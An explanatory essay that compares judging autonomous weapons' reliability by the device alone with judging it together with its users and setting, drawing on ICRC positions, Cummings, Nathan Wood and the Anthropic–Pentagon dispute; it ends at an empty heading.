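# How to judge the reliability of autonomous weapons: the device alone, or the device with its users and setting

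## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to call one reliable?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, its sensors collect data from the surroundings, its software compares the data with a stored description of a target (a shape, a heat signature, a radar frequency), and the weapon attacks when the two match. The person usually knows what kind of thing it will strike and roughly where, but not which object or exactly when. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, aircraft and radars. Some newer ones rely on machine learning, so their software derives its rules from example data rather than from a programmer.

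Engineers, commanders and lawyers have to judge whether such a weapon is reliable enough to use, but they do not all mean the same thing by "reliable".

### Two official definitions

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the US Department of Defense's wording as the model for the most widely shared definition. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they need no further human input to attack.

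The second definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Paragraph 25 of the group's report, quoted by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but in November states gave the group two more years of work and no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

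An automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, contains the Chair's reading of that paragraph shortly before the group adopted it. On that reading, the test is what a system is capable of doing. The group did not take up proposals from some delegations to use the system's design purpose or primary function instead. The Chair also said that a system stays in the class if people give it only a category of target, such as tanks, and leave it to determine which tanks to attack. The Chair distinguished this from a case in which the planners have picked out a specific group themselves, such as one particular enemy formation.

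Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps. Sari's example is a military weather station, which may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The adopted wording is looser. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the unit that finds a target and the unit that strikes it may change from one attack to the next, so it isn't always possible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. NATO's glossary is broader still, since its definition of "weapon system", as Lundgren and Wood point out, includes the personnel the weapon needs in order to work. Anyone testing "the weapon itself" therefore has to decide first where the weapon ends, and the official texts define that boundary differently.

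### From interceptors to drones

Weapons in this class include missile interceptors on ships and around bases, which can be set to detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for approval. Similar systems protect tanks. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the emissions of enemy radars. A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles over an area until its sensors find a matching target. Lundgren and Wood even count landmines, because no operator chooses who sets them off.

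*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Almost all the autonomous weapons then in use had a human supervising them in real time. They attacked objects and vehicles, not people, and armed forces mostly kept them at sea or around military bases, where there were few civilians.

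That picture is seven years old, and the war in Ukraine has changed it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that software on board then chose the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to use visual recognition. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) gives much the same account but draws on the same newspaper, so both depend on a single inference from debris. The case is also hard to classify under the definitions, because people can reasonably disagree about who selected the target when humans chose the place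 and software chose the object.

The Bumblebee, another AI-guided drone flown in Ukraine, is easier to classify. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, it can complete an attack by itself, but only after a human has selected the target. US policy puts such weapons in a separate category, "semi-autonomous".

Some definitions are much narrower. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such definitions serve a political aim and depart from what everyone else is discussing. They also object that the broad definition groups together machines with very different tasks and risks. This matters in practice because a commander can learn almost nothing about the reliability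 of a drone over a town from a figure for an interceptor over open sea, even though both are autonomous weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

In discussions of human control, weapons are classified by the operator's place in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person selects or approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and attack. The US definition of autonomous weapons includes those with a human on or out of the loop, but not those that need a person's approval for each target. Outlook India cautions that these labels are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the actual degree of control depends on design, deployment and whether an operator can intervene in time.

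According to the ICRC, a person on the loop must have a current understanding of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of intervening, such as a communication link. If any of these is missing, the person cannot effectively supervise the weapon.

The US military expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 and reported by Bloomberg in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is currently always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

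### Reliability and its neighbours

In engineering, reliability is the probability that an item performs a required function, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A reliability figure means little without these details. If a manufacturer claims that an interceptor is 95 percent reliable, that could be the share of launches in which the motor ignites or the share in which the interceptor brings down the incoming missile. The trials could have taken place in clear weather or under heavy jamming.

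The words "stated conditions" are part of the ordinary engineering definition, not an addition by critics of autonomous weapons. A device's reliability is always its reliability in some setting, even if that setting is a laboratory bench. People can disagree about which conditions to list. The list might include only temperature, vibration and sea state, or it might also include the crew's training, the civilian traffic in the area and the commander's rules on when to fire.

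The ICRC describes reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without failures or unintended effects. Because this wording includes unintended effects, an interceptor that works perfectly as a machine but brings down an airliner counts as a failure, even though an engineer who defined its function as "hit the tracked object" would record a success. The ICRC also holds that reliability and predictability depend on the environment, how the system interacts with it and how complex the task is, so neither is inherent in the technical design.

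People often use "reliability" to mean several other qualities. Accuracy is how close the weapon comes to its aim point. Correct identification means that the object at the aim point is what the software took it for. A missile that lands within a metre of a school bus because its software classified the bus as a rocket launcher is accurate, despite the grave error in identification. Robustness is how well the weapon maintains its performance when conditions differ from those it was designed or tested for, because of fog, camouflage, jamming or deception.

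Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. It depends on the person, since the engineer who wrote the software may foresee behaviour that would surprise a newly trained operator. The ICRC also distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing the outcome of using it. A good anti-personnel landmine, for example, is highly reliable because it detonates every time something above a certain weight presses on it, and anyone can understand that process. Yet the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when, and it may be a child years later. A radar-hunting loitering munition presents the same problem on a smaller scale. It may dive on the right type of radar every time, but its user does not know which radar it will find or whether there are civilians beside it. A system can also be predictable but unreliable, if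 everyone understands its behaviour but it keeps breaking down.

### What makes a target lawful

Whether a weapon has identified its target correctly depends on what it may legally attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, and its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the parties to a conflict must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, so identifying a target is only part of deciding to attack it.

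An enemy soldier who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, is protected from attack. A soldier can become *hors de combat* within seconds, while wearing the same uniform and showing much the same outline on a thermal camera. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, and it names wounded, sick and surrendering combatants along with civilians.

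Objects change status too, some more readily than others. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its ordinary route, though it looks the same in both cases. A sensor records shape, heat or radio emissions, so it may not detect whether the bus is carrying troops, which determines its legal status.

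### Counting the mistakes

Software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets can produce four outcomes. In an invented example, a weapon searches an area that holds 100 enemy vehicles, all lawful targets, and 900 civilian vehicles.

| | Classed as a target | Not classed as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | True positive: 90 | False negative: 10 |
| Not a lawful target | False positive: 18 | True negative: 882 |

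A false negative is a missed target, which may lead to deaths on the weapon's own side. A false positive puts a protected person or object in danger. Two easily confused measures describe false positives. The *false-positive rate* is how often the system classes an object as a target when it is not a lawful one (18 out of 900 such objects, or 2 percent). *Precision* is the share of objects classed as targets that are lawful targets (90 out of 108, or about 83 percent).

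Now send the same weapon to an area with the same 900 civilian vehicles but only 10 enemy ones, and suppose that its software performs exactly as before. It finds 9 of the 10 and again misclassifies 18 civilian vehicles. The false-positive rate is still 2 percent. Precision has dropped to 9 out of 27, so two of every three vehicles it would attack are civilian. In general, if *p* is the share of lawful targets among all the objects the weapon meets, *t* the share of those targets that it detects and *f* its false-positive rate, then

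precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Engineers can estimate *t* and *f* on a test range, and the estimates will apply in battle to the extent that the range resembles the battlefield. They cannot measure *p* on a test range, because *p* depends on where and when a commander uses the weapon.

An isolated assessment of an autonomous weapon is based on the performance of the device alone. An embedded assessment is based on the weapon's performance for a given task, with given users, in a given operational, command and legal setting.

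## What is the case for judging the weapon by its own performance?

People who judge an autonomous weapon by the performance of the device alone disagree about how to regulate it. Some want to ban all such weapons because they think no machine can identify targets well enough. Others want governments to set a test that a weapon could, at least in principle, pass. Both groups reason that once the weapon is active, its own sensors and software determine what it strikes, so they have to be good enough for the job.

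### The argument from distinction

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the rule of distinction, a weapon that chooses its own targets must reliably tell lawful targets from everyone and everything else.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, or soldiers who are still fighting from soldiers who are *hors de combat*.
3. It is therefore impermissible to use them.

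Nathan Wood summarises the argument in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* and lists its sources, though he rejects it because he thinks reliability depends on the task and the user. The sources include Noel Sharkey's *Saying "no!" to lethal autonomous targeting* (2010), Human Rights Watch's *Losing humanity* (2012), a 2012 chapter by Guarini and Bello on the move from theatres of war without civilians to theatres with them, and Robert Sparrow's *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015), on whether a weapon can recognise surrender.

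The legal case that unreliable weapons are impermissible rests on the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions counts an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". If a weapon's software often mistakes buses for troop carriers, it is hard to see how anyone could direct the weapon at troop carriers.

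The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the weapon must do all the identifying. A commander can do some of it beforehand by choosing where and when to switch the weapon on. An interceptor on a warship far from any shipping lane or air route doesn't need to be able to recognize civilians. Anyone who defends the compatibility of autonomous weapons with distinction, the subject of a 2020 article by Winter in the *International & Comparative Law Quarterly*, can therefore either dispute the claim that machines identify targets badly or point to uses in which the machine has few distinctions to make.

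The ICRC partly accepts the second reply. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) contrasts two weapons. One looks for the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

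Critics make two claims about how badly machines identify targets, one of which is technical. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the US military had spent heavily for 20 years or more on software to recognise moving targets, but that the software still had high false-positive rates. She illustrated the problem with a vision algorithm that failed on road vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side. An overturned bus, though rare in traffic, is ordinary on a battlefield. Her examples are seven years old, so they show little about current software. Cummings also thought it "far too premature" to say that machines would always fail.

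The other claim is that legal status can depend, as with the bus that carries troops, on things no sensor records. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief keeps protection from attack if the aim is to sell them, but a thief who wants to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. The two cases may look identical to a camera. In the ICRC's view, such judgements are qualitative, and no programmer can turn them into numbers in a target profile. If that is right, better cameras and more training data won't solve the problem. But the ICRC supports this view with legal reasoning and examples, and it concedes that human decision-makers already find these judgements hard.

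### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

The argument is strongest for people who are *hors de combat*. A commander can often avoid civilians by choosing the place and time of an attack, but wounded and surrendering soldiers are in the same trenches as the soldiers who are still fighting.

States do not agree on a signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon and France are among those that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it only as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers are also hard to recognise. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical help, which could look like an advance. The ICRC cites Sparrow's article to support its view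 that a weapon working from generalised target profiles cannot reliably interpret such gestures.

This problem is made worse because a weapon's precision, the share of the people it attacks who are lawful targets, depends on who is present. Suppose a weapon correctly classes nine out of ten fighting soldiers as targets and nine out of ten wounded or surrendering soldiers as protected. Early in a battle it meets 95 fighting soldiers and 5 wounded ones. It would attack about 86 people, more than 99 percent of them lawful targets. An hour later, 80 of the 100 soldiers have surrendered or are wounded. The weapon would now attack 18 people who are still fighting and 8 who are not. Its precision has fallen to 69 percent because fewer soldiers are fighting, although the software performs exactly as before.

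A defender can answer that artillery shells don't recognise surrender either. Wood similarly suggests that since armies may shell a trench without a fresh judgement before each round, they might also send an autonomous system to clear it, within narrow limits of place and time. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that seeks out individuals, because a swarm of drones looking for human shapes would target a wounded man whom a barrage might hit only by chance. The ICRC warns that such a swarm might leave no survivors, and that its use could then breach the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

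### Certifying the device

The same weaknesses can also be a reason to test weapons harder. Testing the device by itself has practical advantages. Engineers can repeat the test to check the result, and they can compare two competing weapons on the same course. A government can write the required score into a contract and refuse any weapon that falls short.

Testing a weapon alone also makes it harder to blame the user for a bad result. Suppose a drone strikes an ambulance at dusk. The manufacturer says the crew should never have flown it in poor light, and the crew says nobody told them so. If an examiner had tested the software by itself on a few hundred ambulances at dusk before the army bought it, everyone would know how often it mistakes them for troop carriers, and nobody could attribute those mistakes to a crew.

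Cummings proposed a version of this. She wanted to replace the "meaningful human control" over weapons that campaigners for a ban usually demand with "meaningful human certification". She found "control" too vague because it could mean launching the weapon from thousands of miles away or watching it until impact with the ability to abort. She also doubted that people in combat control very much. Even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information.

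She supported this with two American mistakes. In April 1994, US F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague who was talking to the fighters did not know that. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. In May 1999, the US Air Force dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse, but they worked from faulty maps and their review process missed the error.

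People were in control in both cases. But certifying the bomb's accuracy would not have prevented the embassy bombing, because the mistake was in the choice of coordinates.

Cummings therefore asked for certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, people would certify both that a target is legitimate and the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, the weapon would have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. (People choose the Tomahawk's exact target, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Cummings used "autonomous" more loosely.) If a weapon ever met the standard against moving targets, she argued, armed forces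 would be obliged to use it.

To give the certificate force, she put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the military branches that buy from them. They would have to certify their weapons to international standards, which did not exist yet, and prove they had strong safeguards against hacking. She also wanted to end the US policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, especially for autonomous weapons.

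Cummings acknowledged that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors, because they could not predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify something. It is therefore unclear how much a test of the device can establish. The proposal also requires examiners to choose the "similar circumstances" in which to compare the weapon with humans. A weapon may beat a tired pilot but not a rested one, so the result can depend on how tired the human is, how much time he has and what his headquarters has told him.

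### Weapons that nobody can predict

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a human user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Its legal starting point is a customary rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which means that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC connects this to the parts of the device:

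- whether the stored target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective
- how accurately the sensors detect what they need to match that profile
- how reliably the software and other components trigger the strike
- how accurately the strike lands.

The ICRC regards using a system as "tantamount to blind firing" if it is so opaque that users cannot foresee what it will do. Such a weapon fails because of its design, whoever the users are. The ICRC also holds that commanders may not use even a generally acceptable weapon if they cannot foresee its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. It therefore judges both the device and the device in its setting, and a weapon must pass both tests.

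It is less clear which weapons the ban would cover. In its main legal analysis, the ICRC is most concerned about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun. Its closing recommendations are broader, saying that weapons which "incorporate machine learning" are likely to be unpredictable. Engineers can train a network and freeze it before installing it in a drone, so that its rules stay the same throughout the mission. The drone may still behave unexpectedly in a scene unlike its training data, but engineers can test the same software that will fly. Such a drone might be lawful under the narrower reading of the ban but probably not under the broader one.

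The ICRC also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from probabilities alone. Such a swarm may show behaviour that emerges only from the interaction of many units, so predictions about it would have to take the form of probability distributions. Artillery shells also scatter, so the objection must be to the kind of uncertainty involved. Gunners know roughly where shells will fall around a point they have chosen, but it may be uncertain what a swarm will attack at all. On the worry about opacity, Wood replies that assault dogs and human soldiers are also opaque and can still be highly reliable.

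In August 2026 the ICRC urged states in Geneva to keep two passages of their draft text. One prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other requires the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. In an advocacy paper that month, the ICRC (2026) describes the wider plan as "two-tier", meaning that states would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest.

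### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, which supplies AI to the US military, also cited unreliability as a reason against such weapons. US national security agencies use its Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was referring only to weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, a narrower class than the one in US policy.

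Amodei did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical" for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His argument also went beyond the model, since he wrote that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". A supplier has some credibility when it turns down business because of its own product's weaknesses. But Amodei gave no error rate and no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from his statement how far short the models fall or what would change his mind.

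The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Michael's complaint is about who decides whether a weapon is reliable enough, and it would apply even if Amodei were right about the technology.

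The dispute went to court, and Anthropic kept its restriction. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the case, reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that one of the department's measures against Anthropic was unlawful. In late September a federal appeals court upheld another measure, taken under a different statute, that excludes Claude from the department's supply chain. Pentagon officials had argued that commanders could not be certain the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Both sides therefore called the same product unreliable, Anthropic because it might select targets badly and the department because it might refuse to work. They had different "required functions" in mind, and a test of the device could settle their disagreement only after they agreed on one.

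### Objections that no reliability figure could answer

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would want to ban even a future weapon that passed every test and never mistook a protected person for a lawful target.

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how often the machine is wrong. In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral red line", according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Carolyne Melanie Regimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told reporters that the decision to take a human life must always remain with a human. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said in an interview in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026) that these weapons reduce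 people to data and let a machine process decide who lives and who dies.

Cummings takes the opposite view. If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, she would require armies to use it, even though this would be wrong under the moral objection. Test data can't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether only the number of wrongful deaths counts or whether it also matters, to the victim or to anyone else, how the decision to kill was made.

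Part of the ICRC's legal analysis, like the ethical objections it treats separately, does not depend on error rates. The ICRC holds that the obligations in the law of war fall on people, who must determine whether each attack is lawful, remain accountable for that decision and cannot delegate it to a machine. On this view, a commander who activates a weapon without thinking about what it may strike has failed in a duty even if the weapon then hits only tanks.

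Objections about accountability and misuse are partly independent of how reliable the weapon is. Human rights groups worry that it will be harder to hold anyone responsible for a machine's fatal errors. Better reliability would make these errors rarer, but it would not determine who is responsible for those that still occur. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people. Better reliability could make this problem worse, since it would make the weapons more useful to these groups too.

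The moral objection seems to cover more weapons than the ICRC's proposed treaty clause would prohibit. The clause would ban weapons whose target profile represents a person, but it would still allow a weapon to search for tanks, which have crews inside. If it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, it is not obvious why that principle should no longer apply to soldiers once they climb into a tank. The ICRC can give a legal reason for the difference, because a tank remains a military objective while a soldier's status may change within seconds. But that reason is about the risk of error, so it is part of the argument from reliability.

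## What is the case for judging the weapon with its users and setting?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology who writes on the ethics and law of war, accepts that weapons must be reliable and that states must test them. But he argues that a weapon's reliability depends on where it operates and who uses it. Wood (2024) would ask, "Is this system reliable for task X, when used by user Y?"

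His reasons concern the environment, the ability to predict what a weapon will do, the skill of its users and the work of its support crews. Some of these reasons support his conclusion better than others.

### Rifles and sandstorms

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood starts with a simple case, a rifle that counts as "reliable" if it rarely jams. It will jam more often in the field than in a laboratory, and more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one. A swamp may be worse still, and a sandy desert worst of all. A rifle that works well can become unreliable within an hour if a sandstorm hits. Some weapons are less reliable than others on average but more reliable in the one environment they were made for. Wood concludes that a single reliability score between 0 and 1 would give people false confidence.

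A rifle's average reliability depends on where it is fired. Suppose rifle A jams once in 1,000 rounds in a forest and ten times in 1,000 in a desert, while rifle B jams four times in 1,000 in both. An army that fires 90 percent of its rounds in forests and the rest in deserts would average 1.9 jams per 1,000 rounds with A and 4 with B. An army that does the reverse would average 9.1 with A and 4 with B. To give each rifle a single score, someone has to decide how much each environment counts, which depends on the war they expect to fight.

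Reliability engineers already accept this, since their definition of reliability includes "stated conditions". A good test report would list the jam rate in each climate. The first step in Wood's argument is therefore a valid objection to people who quote a figure without its conditions, but not to reliability engineering.

Wood adds more when he includes people among the conditions for judging a weapon's reliability. Engineers could always have included them, but they did not always have standards for doing so. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found a lack of specific standards for continuously checking autonomous weapons, and therefore too little assurance that they would be reliable and predictable in relation to their human interface. Wood also makes the people who deploy a weapon responsible for checking that the conditions in the test report still hold where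 they want to use it.

Wood makes a weaker and a stronger claim about blanket verdicts. In his article's summary, he writes that reliability assessments are "less likely" to support blanket conclusions about particular weapons. Later, he writes that unreliability "will not underpin any broad or blanket conclusions". Only the weaker claim follows from the rifle example. If a rifle jams on every third round in the laboratory and more often everywhere else, its reliability depends on the setting, but no army should buy it. To reject a weapon altogether, a critic only has to show that it is too unreliable even in the realistic setting where it performs best.

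Critics can argue this about weapons that hunt individual soldiers, since there are wounded people on almost every battlefield. Wood would then have to name a realistic setting in which such a weapon does well enough, which requires evidence about its sensors and software. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) offers some. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a machine would only have to recognise gestures such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands. Wood thinks machines can do this reliably, but his evidence is weak for a capability on which lives would depend. His example is a type of South Korean sentry system that is only "claimed" to recognise signs of surrender, and he relies on two articles from 2015.

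Even Wood judges one class of weapon by its design alone, without asking who would use it or where. Lundgren and Wood hold that it would be illegal to deploy a weapon that can change its own programming in the field, because nobody could test it adequately beforehand or predict its behaviour well enough. They consider such systems worth banning in advance. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, leave room for such exceptions when they write that a system itself will "rarely" indicate whether people may use it.

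### The dog and its owner

Wood then argues that people cannot consider a system reliable unless they can predict what it will do, and that some people predict better than others. An owner may know exactly how a dog will behave when a stranger has no idea. Wood infers that reliability also depends on the user, at least to the extent that predictability does.

But predicting how a weapon will perform is different from affecting how it performs. If an expert and a novice launch identical weapons from the same place, at the same moment and with the same settings, the weapons should perform equally well, even if only the expert can foresee the result. The novice does lack a good reason to rely on the weapon, and perhaps Wood means only this, since he writes about when a system can be "deemed" reliable.

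People can also predict a system without understanding it. After 10,000 successful trials, even a novice would have good grounds to expect another success under the same conditions. This is consistent with Wood's point about opaque but reliable assault dogs. Some of the knowledge that separates an expert from a novice is therefore information that an army could print in a manual. The rest comes from experience, like a handler's feel for a particular animal, and is harder to pass on.

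### A missile that strikes the wrong transmitter

Being able to predict what a weapon will do still affects the results, because it helps people decide when not to use it. Wood gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which generally lock onto the strongest radio source in a cone-shaped area and destroy it. Most can't distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military one, so if a crew fires one where a civilian radar has the strongest signal, it will hit that radar. Wood says that the missiles in this case "predictably misbehave". They follow their rule exactly, and he blames the people who negligently used them in the wrong place.

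Suppose that crews consider firing such a missile on 100 occasions, and that the strongest source is civilian on 30 of them. The missile always hits the strongest source. A crew that doesn't know this rule fires every time and hits 70 military transmitters and 30 civilian ones. A trained crew first checks the area for civilian transmitters. It holds fire on 27 of the 30 occasions when the strongest source is civilian, but also mistakenly on 5 of the 70 when it is military. It therefore fires 68 times and hits 65 military transmitters and 3 civilian ones. With the same missile, training raises the share of strikes on lawful targets from 70 percent to about 96 percent.

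In this example the missile is 100 percent reliable at following its rule, but that doesn't make an air traffic controller safe. The civilians nearby need to know how often the missile and its crew together strike the wrong transmitter. But the trained crew could hold its fire only because it knew the missile's rule, which engineers can confirm by testing the missile by itself.

Wood's account of who is at fault is less convincing. If we judge the users as part of the system, we should also count the mistakes they ordinarily make. Suppose that most trained crews keep firing near civilian radars because their display doesn't show the radars. It would be odd to call this system reliable and its users inept, since the missile, display and crew are together unreliable for that task. Wood's phrase "the ineptitude of human users" fits one careless crew, but not a mistake that most crews would make.

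### Marines and mechanics

Users can also change how the device itself performs. Wood imagines a random person firing a rifle in a laboratory and a trained marine firing one in a sandy desert. The marine regularly clears sand from the breech and tries to keep more out, so the rifle may jam less than expected in a desert.

Wood also expects the marine to achieve his goal more reliably than the novice, even in the harsher conditions. That is plausible, but Wood has changed the function under discussion from firing without a jam to accomplishing a task. A good marksman can get good results from a poor rifle. An army that measured only those results would not know whether to buy better rifles or train more marines, so it has to measure the rifle separately.

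The comparison applies only partly to autonomous weapons. A marine can clear a jam between shots, but nobody can repair or redirect a loitering munition that has lost its communication link. Its users have to apply their skill before launch, when they maintain the weapon, choose its settings and decide where to send it.

Autonomous weapons may need many support staff. Wood estimates that a robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist to handle processing faults and an armaments specialist to keep it loaded, as well as any crew needed to transport it and its communications equipment, whereas a human rifleman needs only a rifle. He cites Jack Watling's argument in War on the Rocks (2024) that robotic systems are likely to increase both the number of people in a force and the range of skills it needs. If the support crew is slow to notice that the enemy is jamming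 the weapon, the weapon may fail even if its software is excellent.

Wood claims that nobody can establish such facts in a laboratory or through "sterile testing and evaluation". This is true of a bench test, but an army can take the weapon, its mechanics and a jammer to a training range and count the failures. Wood offers no such counts. His examples show that users can affect reliability, but not by how much, and a crew might make a good device less reliable. Experiments on human-machine teams are better evidence on that point than a hypothetical example of marines.

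*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, reports research suggesting that an organisation's ability to assess risks accurately and deploy reliable systems depends at least as much on bureaucratic and organisational factors as on technical ones. This strengthens the case for looking beyond the device, but it also makes reliability harder to judge, because a badly run army will have less reliable weapons and will probably assess them less reliably too.

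### Control before launch

Embedded assessment judges a weapon together with its users and setting. It can be applied to any weapon, however it is operated, including one that nobody can call back after launch. Someone who favors it therefore need not insist on a human in the loop, meaning a user who approves each attack. A weapon that needs approval for every target might still do badly in an embedded assessment if its operator has two seconds to decide and a blurred picture to go by.

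For Wood, responsible use means that people have made sure a deployment will comply with the law and ethics of war, which they can do in advance. He therefore thinks an army may arguably send an autonomous system to clear a purely military trench without a human approving each attack, just as it may shell such a trench. The human decisions that matter are the choice of weapon, place and time.

His later article makes this example harder to defend. Wood writes that soldiers clearing a trench are better placed than pilots or gunners to recognise who is *hors de combat*, because they can see the people in front of them and hear screams. The law therefore expects more of them. He also says that what an autonomous weapon can recognise depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. A drone with a camera inside the trench is more like the soldiers there than like a gunner.

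In a footnote, Wood adds that the ban on denying quarter would prohibit a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant. Autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*. Otherwise armies must use them in a way that spares the wounded by default, for instance in single strikes, with no second blast to kill people wounded by the first. A machine that moves along a trench from one soldier to the next strikes repeatedly, so it would need to recognise wounded soldiers, even if the army may not need a human in the loop to use it lawfully. The 2024 example does not include this requirement.

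The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* develops a similar idea into a procedure. It argues that operators in Ukraine can no longer count on having the communication link, time and attention to approve each attack. A Ukrainian commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. The post proposes that commanders classify areas of the battlefield by risk for a limited time, then match the level of autonomy to the area and to the system's certified capabilities. A drone might be allowed to select its own targets for six hours in an evacuated strip of land but not in the next village. Commanders would exercise their legal responsibility when they choose the program and mark the map, rather than at each attack.

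Australia has described its own controls in a similar way. *Meaningful human command* (2023) says they begin with design and development, continue through testing, legal review and certification, and include training personnel in the law and in how to use the weapon. Both the Australian scheme and the Lieber Institute post still require someone to certify what the device can do, so judging the weapon with its users and setting includes judging the device alone.

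### Choosing a favourable setting

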